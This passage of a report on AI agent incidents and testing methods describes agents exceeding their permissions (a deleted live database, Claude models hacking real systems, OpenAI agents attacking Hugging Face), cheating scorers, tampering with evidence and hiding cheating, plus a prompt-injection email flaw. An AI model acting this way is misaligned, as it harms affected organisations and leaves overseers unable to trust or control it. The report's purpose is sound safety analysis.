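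Kumar and colleagues coded their records by mechanism. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needed a source and a quotation that supported it. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the study does not measure how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which the paper acknowledges as a conflict of interest.

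The most relevant part of the registry is the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Adding up the paper's detailed counts gives:

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| A real attack or attempted attack | 56 | 44 |
| A failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| A security flaw that someone disclosed responsibly | 164 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
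| Total | 336 | 81 |

Of these records, 24% describe actual harm, but that percentage mostly reflects how many flaws and demonstrations researchers published. If they had published half as many, the share would have been about 37%, even if agents had behaved the same way. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%.

Actual harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants, but this difference isn't evidence about the effect of autonomy. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 are disclosed flaws or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. Among failures with no attacker, harm occurred in all four assistant records and in 13 of the 16 records about fully autonomous agents. These samples are too small to show that assistants are more dangerous.

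Of the 81 harmful records, 34 (42%) involved no attacker. In some of these, agents ran destructive commands or published things nobody had asked them to. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. An agent could therefore pass all of them and still delete the wrong files unprompted. The registry can show which failures exist but not how often they occur, because it doesn't count the tasks agents carried out.

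Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has a much lower threshold. This website collects complaints about agents from public posts, and it had 3,607 on file, none of them verified. A language model sorted them, and one complaint can have several labels:

| Label or severity | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness, or doing more than the user asked | 43.4% |
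| Other misalignment | 43.1% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Unauthorized access | 6.6% |
| Cheating on the task | 6.0% |
| Negligible or minor harm | 78.8% |
| Severe harm | 3.4% |

This is the closest thing to a public record of near-misses for AI agents. Its large "other misalignment" category resembles "operator takeover" in the disengagement reports, since it may contain many different failures. The share of each type of failure also depends on who reports them. Programmers who post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, will notice a deleted folder immediately but may never discover that an agent cheated on a test, so cheating could be much more common than the 6% figure would lead readers to think.

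### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent had been told repeatedly to make no changes. Kumar and colleagues classify it as semi-autonomous because it was working on a task a user had given it but issued several consequential commands without asking for approval of each.

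A short account like this shows what harm occurred but not what caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides possible causes into three groups: how developers trained and designed the system, the inputs and outside conditions the system encountered, and errors in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. The agent might have lost track of the instruction, misread what its command would do, or given finishing the job more weight than the instruction. Telling these apart would require the agent's logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. Voluntary databases seldom contain either.

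*The CASE Framework* (2026), another study that codes agent incidents, assigns each incident one main cause: a flaw in one agent's design, a problem between agents, human overseers who lacked the means to act, or an operational failure such as poor deployment or monitoring. The deletion could reasonably count as a design flaw, because the agent should have obeyed the freeze, or as an operational failure, because the agent shouldn't have been able to delete live data. Investigators of the Tempe crash had the same difficulty choosing one main cause.

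### Claude models that acted on real systems

Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed even though it had the logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents involved seven test runs, four of them by the same model against the same target.

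In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. The models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They also kept pursuing their tasks when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness.

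To test these explanations, Anthropic restarted runs partway through and changed the evidence in front of the model. The results differed by model:

- Claude Mythos 5, whose actions Anthropic found the most worrying, stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the evidence included signs that nobody had authorized this.
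- An internal research model had stopped during the real incident after concluding that the system was real. When Anthropic restarted its run, it usually carried on, so the original stop may have been luck.

This is stronger evidence than Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, in which the company changed several things at once. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. Like the narrative in a crash report, a model's reasoning text is an account of events from the party whose conduct is in question.

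These incidents also come with exposure data, which is rare. Anthropic's July report on Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three of the incidents, which comprised six runs. It missed the fourth. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. Different denominators give very different rates:

| Denominator | Harmful runs | Rate |
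|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the later search | 7 | About 1 in 69 million |
| Test runs that might have had internet access | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Runs of Claude Mythos 5 in a rebuilt version of the situation | Not stated | About 80% |

The first two rates are low mainly because the situation was rare. Waymo's school bus violations per mile have the same weakness. The last rate estimates what Mythos 5 does once it is in that situation, although a rebuilt test may not match the original.

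Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted the incidents. The company had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic has given METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the four incidents do not include one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the institute deliberately gave it internet access.

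### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had already examined the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

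Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. The agents then worked together on a general way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They often recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. They also wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they put some effort into getting around a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

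The 700 attackers' failures were not independent, because one agent assigned work to hundreds of others and many faced the same obstacle. Five Waymos that drove past the same ramp closure in one day raise a similar counting problem, although those cars were not coordinating with each other. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, a coordinated campaign like the attack would count as one record, however many agents took part.

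OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. In an earlier case, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki to exchange messages. The company seems to have known about this for months before it became public, and to have kept quiet (Moody, 2026).

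METR's investigation is the closest equivalent so far to an NTSB report on an agent incident, but METR was in a much weaker position than the NTSB, which can subpoena evidence and decides what to investigate. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, which excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions without an explanation in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. It also acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

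Three researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the evidence, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. A crashed car's data recorder can be damaged or incomplete, but investigators have no reason to suspect that the car edited it.

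### Cheating rates from controlled tests

A controlled test solves the denominator problem because the tester decides how many times each agent faces a situation. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

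| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Unlike California's disengagement reports, the tracker uses the same tasks and the same definition for every model.

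The average still depends on which situations Gray Swan included. An agent's overall cheating rate is:

*overall rate = sum over situations of (share of tasks in that situation × cheating rate in it)*

Suppose agents face only two kinds of task, tempting and routine. Agent A cheats in 50% of tempting tasks and never in routine ones, while agent B cheats in 10% of both. In a test with equal numbers of each, A cheats in 25% of tasks and B in 10%. If only 5% of real tasks are tempting, A's rate falls to 2.5% and B's stays at 10%, so A cheats less often than B. These numbers are invented. Nobody has published the real shares of tempting and routine tasks, and incident databases can't supply them because they don't record ordinary tasks.

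Different tests also produce different rates. Every model the UK's AI Security Institute examined tried to cheat at least sometimes on its hacking tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models used in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%. Models often failed to admit this when questioned afterwards, which is a reason not to rely on agents to report their own failures.

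Experiments can also isolate a cause that an investigator can only infer. METR saw cheating spread through a message board but could not rerun the week without the board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents could see no earlier work by teammates, 33% cheated in the first round. When they saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. When they saw one that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% did. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among those with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. These results support METR's view that cheating can spread, though Vaid's agents faced situations designed for the experiments.

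Some failures are hard to study in an artificial setting. In Anthropic's rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so the result doesn't show what they would do to a real system.

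## Choosing which failures to test in AI agents

Developers can't test an AI agent on every task users might give it, so they have to choose which ones to test. Several people have drawn lessons from driverless cars for AI in general.

### Lessons that others have drawn from driving

Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, set out five lessons in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The driving records support some better than others:

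| Cummings's lesson | What the driving records show | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Human error moves from the driver to the programmer | Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, but Waymo has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers | Strong, though the total number of errors can still fall |
| AI failures are hard to predict | Few people foresaw a courtesy rule overriding a stop rule, but work zones were an obvious risk | Partial |
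| AI can't judge when its information is too poor to act on | Cruise's taxi drove on with a woman underneath it, but Waymos asked for help at dark traffic signals | Partial |
| Maintaining AI matters as much as creating it | One software release made Waymos pass school buses, and several later repairs did not hold | Strong |
| Failures can spread through a whole system | Waymos made 1,593 long stops during one power cut | Strong |

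Cummings illustrates the point about maintenance with a March 2023 crash in which a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar readings. Cummings also wrote that self-driving cars had roughly twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but Teoh and colleagues later found a lower rate for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers.

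Koopman now applies his work on robotaxis to other AI that acts in the physical world. According to *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026), he sees "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) gives one reason. If there are many rare kinds of dangerous situations, finding enough of them before release may cost too much, so companies also have to monitor their cars after release. Waymo's school bus repair supports this view, because the violations continued even though Waymo had validated the update before release.

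*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries and emphasizes near misses. In one hospital study it cites, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Waymo's school bus violations were also near misses, which supports the same emphasis for driving.

They also found that companies use loopholes. Some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined a voluntary, confidential reporting scheme modelled on a successful one in aviation. In health care, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer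 should therefore expect any incident record to be incomplete, and estimate how incomplete it is before using it to choose tests.

### Sorting failures by mechanism

Suppose one agent deletes a customer database, another overwrites a colleague's report and a third emails an old price list. If each agent acted on information that had changed since it last checked, the failures share a mechanism despite their different outcomes, and one family of tests can cover all three. But two deleted databases may need different tests if one agent forgot an instruction and the other misunderstood a command.

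Language models can do much of this sorting. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) used one model to infer the cause of each failure from recordings of robots and car crashes, and another to group the explanations. It set aside failures that fitted no group as possible new kinds. For kitchen robots, the inferred cause matched an expert's in 76% of simulated failures but only 57% of real ones. Newer models would probably do better, but they could still give plausible explanations that are wrong.

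*SWE-Touch* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses a more careful procedure. Each failed run receives two independent judgments, and an adjudicator settles any disagreement by going back to the original evidence. The adjudicator may also answer that the evidence is insufficient, because a forced guess would direct some of the tests at the wrong mechanism.

### Estimating what the records missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, then catching a second group to see how many are tagged. This method is called capture–recapture, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

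All the numbers in the following example are invented. A developer receives complaints from users about 40 separate failures in one month. Staff who read the agent's logs for the same month find 30 failures, 12 of which users had also complained about. Users therefore caught 12 of the 30 failures in the logs, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all failures, then:

*total failures ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100*

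The two records together contain 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are missing from both. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 140.

Researchers have used the method to estimate road deaths. In Malawi, police records gave 0.075 deaths per 1,000 person-years and hospital records gave 0.051, but *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* combined them to estimate about 0.2. The World Health Organization reached a similar estimate using very different methods. In Bamako, the capital of Mali, *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* estimated twice as many crash victims as police had recorded and four times as many as health facilities had.

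The formula is easy to misuse. *Retraction* (2026), a notice in the journal PLOS One, concerns a similar study of Ethiopia whose estimates nobody could reproduce from its own counts. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If the developer fails to recognize two of the 12 shared failures as matches, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 120.

The most important assumption is that being in one record doesn't make a failure more likely to be in the other. Conspicuous failures usually break this assumption because users and staff both notice them, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The two main public databases of AI incidents have the same problem, since a famous failure will probably be in both.

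One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each mechanism:

| Invented numbers | Rules in conflict | Unnoticed change | Bad response to an error | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | 12 | 16 | 12 | 40 |
| Found in logs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| In both | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 80 | 20 | 130 |

The total is now 130 because the single estimate had undercounted the quiet failures in the middle column. But the figure of 80 depends on only two matches, and a third would reduce it to 53. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) notes that software inspections need at least four inspectors for usable estimates, so an estimate from two records is weak. Reading a random sample of logs very thoroughly is a better remedy. If the readers catch every kind of failure equally often, the formula works even when users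 complain mostly about dramatic ones.

### Estimating how many failures will be of new kinds

Capture–recapture estimates how many failures there were, but the developer also needs to know how often future failures will be of a kind nobody has seen. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the idea to software testing, treating bugs like species in a rainforest.

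Suppose that the developer draws a random sample of 60 failures from the logs and finds that 9 of them are the only one of their kind. Take any one of the 60 and ask whether the other 59 include its kind. For 9 of them, the answer is no. The next failure will be in almost the same position relative to the 60, so:

*chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ 9 ÷ 60 = 15%*

This is a share of failures, not of tasks. If the 60 failures came from 6,000 tasks, the chance that the next task produces a new kind of failure is 9 in 6,000, or 0.15%.

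The estimate is rough because the sample is small. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites an upper limit of about 1/*n* on the estimate's average squared error, where *n* is the number of observations. With 60 failures, the typical error could be as large as 13 percentage points.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that the estimate is cautious because some kinds of failure seen only once are common. It is cautious only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 observations, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of samples. They also point out that the data must record every encounter. In a list with one entry per bug, every kind appears once, so the formula gives 100%. Incident registries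 that merge repeated events are therefore unsuitable.

Logs that include successful tasks are much better than records of failures alone, because calculating a failure rate requires knowing how much the agents were used. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects such logs from programmers who agree to have their coding agents' work recorded. By September 2026 it had more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool uses, though it covers only volunteers working on public code.

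*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures in 5,001 of these sessions into 538 kinds, then repeatedly drew sessions at random, as if testing a new agent. At the start, when every failure counted as new, the chance that a session would produce a new kind of failure was about 15%. It fell slowly to below 10%. The paper's method gives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%.

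So even after thousands of sessions, perhaps half of the failures were still of new kinds. This resembles the second of Koopman's two imaginary cars, which has a very large number of rare surprises, and suggests that the invented 15% is optimistic for coding agents.

But the result depends on how finely researchers divide failures. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided the same wearable-sensor data into 14, 44 and then 78 categories, and the share of activity with too few examples rose each time. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it.

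### Dividing a test budget

The estimated totals show which mechanisms are common, but the developer also has to consider how much harm each failure does and how often the agent will be in situations where that failure could happen. The invented example continues below, with harm measured in hours of lost work. The developer expects the next version to work in shared folders much more often, which will triple its exposure to unnoticed changes.

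| Invented numbers | Rules in conflict | Unnoticed change | Bad response to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated failures per month | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| Hours lost per failure | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Hours lost per month now | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Change in exposure | None | Three times as much | None |
| Expected hours lost per month | 120 | 240 | 200 |

Unnoticed changes cause the least harm now but will cause the most after the expansion. Waymo's expansion onto freeways changed its exposure in a similar way.

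The developer must also reserve part of the budget for failures that nobody has recorded. If 15% of future failures will be of new kinds, and each does *w* times as much harm as a known kind, their share of the expected harm is:

*share = 0.15w ÷ (0.15w + 0.85)*

If new kinds of failure are no more harmful than known ones, 15% of test runs go to hypothetical failures. If new kinds are three times as harmful, perhaps because nobody has prepared for them, the share rises to 35%. Out of 1,000 runs, the developer would then use 350 to test hypothetical failures and 650 to test recorded ones. Dividing the 650 in proportion to expected harm gives about 139 runs for conflicting rules, 279 for unnoticed changes and 232 for bad responses to errors.

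These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Future tasks will resemble the logged ones, apart from the known change in exposure.
- The developer has sorted and matched the failures correctly.
- Within each mechanism, users and staff find failures independently.
- Hours of lost work are a fair measure of harm.
- A test run aimed at a hypothetical failure is as useful as one aimed at a recorded failure.

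The last assumption is the weakest. Good's formula estimates how often new kinds of failure will occur, not what they are, so many hypothetical tests will check for failures that the agent doesn't have. But the hundredth test of a well-understood failure may also add very little. The division is therefore a starting point, and the developer should move runs to whichever tests keep finding problems.

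Some of the 350 runs should use ordinary tasks chosen at random, because these can reveal failures nobody thought of. The rest could test the agent's own precautions, such as "ask before spending money", in situations where following them does harm.

### Four driving failures as agent tests

Waymo's school bus defect arose from a conflict between two reasonable rules. An equivalent test might tell an agent to send a customer's invoice today, but also to get the finance department's approval before sending anything, when nobody in finance replies. The tester can vary the order of the instructions, the urgency of the deadline and whether the agent can see the conflict from the start. The agent passes if it holds the invoice and tells the user why. These tests also need cases in which approval has arrived, because otherwise an agent that never sends anything would get a perfect score.

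The same defect was a regression, so the developer should repeat old tasks after every update. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did something similar at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the results with what happened after release.

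When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But its estimates of the rates themselves were, for GPT-5.4, no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst estimate, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Such differences are a serious problem for agents, because their tools and files are harder to reproduce than a conversation.

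Regression tests also need many repetitions. Cummings points out in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that a large language model can answer the same question differently each time. If an update raises a failure rate from 1% to 3%, the developer needs roughly 770 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten runs of each would usually show no failures.

Closed freeway lanes are a temporary change to a familiar place. SWE-Touch, in which a user edits the code that an agent is working on, is a model for testing how agents handle such changes. In another test, the agent's notes could describe a server as a spare machine, and the tester could then put it into live use for a week. The tester can announce the change in a message, record it only in a file on the server, or announce it so early that the agent may have lost track of it. The agent passes if it checks the server's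 current status before doing anything irreversible. A further variation, based on Cruise's bus crash, could have a tool give a correct reading that contradicts what the agent expects.

Cruise's taxi did much of its harm after the first impact. Koopman drew lessons from that crash about building an accurate picture of the scene after a collision and about situations in which stopping isn't enough. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an agent's small early error can lead to much more harmful actions later.

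A test could make a data transfer fail halfway, leaving some records in both places and some in neither. The tester then checks whether the agent notices the error, avoids making it worse and reports it honestly. In some versions, the right response should be to stop. To catch agents that have learned only to stop, other versions should require the agent to restore access first, because stopping immediately would leave customers locked out of their accounts.

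### Where agents differ from cars

People have attacked driverless cars mostly with traffic cones, but agents face capable and persistent attackers. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email make it release private data without the user clicking anything. An attacker who knows about a weakness can trigger it every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a million tasks.

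Past frequency is a poor guide to attacks because an attacker may deliberately choose a kind that the developer has never seen. Sorting failures by mechanism and rerunning tests after updates still help, but the budget calculation does not apply. Security needs its own budget, which the developer should spend on people and programs that search for the most damaging input.

Agents also lack a fixed operational design domain. A robotaxi company can keep its cars off freeways, but users may ask a general-purpose agent to do almost anything. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between test tasks and real tasks, but only if the developer knows how the two differ. Logs of coding sessions are little help in predicting how an agent will handle medical records. The estimates remain useful for the kinds of task in the logs, but the developer has to repeat them when the agent gets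 a new tool or a new group of users. Limiting an agent's permissions can also create a domain, since an agent that can draft emails but not send them has fewer ways to fail.

AI agents may behave differently because they are in a test, though nothing in the driving records suggests that cars do. An agent that suspects a test might behave more carefully, which could make the results look too good. The results could also look too bad if the agent does something harmful because it believes nothing is real, as two Claude models did in Anthropic's reconstruction of an incident.

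Tests based on real conversations reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models recognized these tests much less often than traditional evaluations, and suspected a test about as rarely as they did in real use. Failures recorded during real work can still show which mechanisms to test, but developers shouldn't treat a test's failure rate as the real rate until monitoring after release has confirmed it.

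The most serious objection is that some harms are too rare or too large to wait for. Even 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 3,300, which would be far too high for an action that could kill many people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely unlikely event could do unlimited damage. Pal and colleagues propose weighting rare situations by their consequences, but that requires estimating the consequences of events that have never happened.

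The procedure can help with such harms only by testing the steps that might lead to them. An agent that gets around an access restriction to finish a harmless task has done little damage, but the same behaviour could contribute to a disaster elsewhere. Developers can record and test these near misses before a disaster happens. These tests don't cover a catastrophe without warning signs, so developers also need limits that hold even when the agent fails, such as withholding dangerous permissions or requiring a person to approve irreversible actions.
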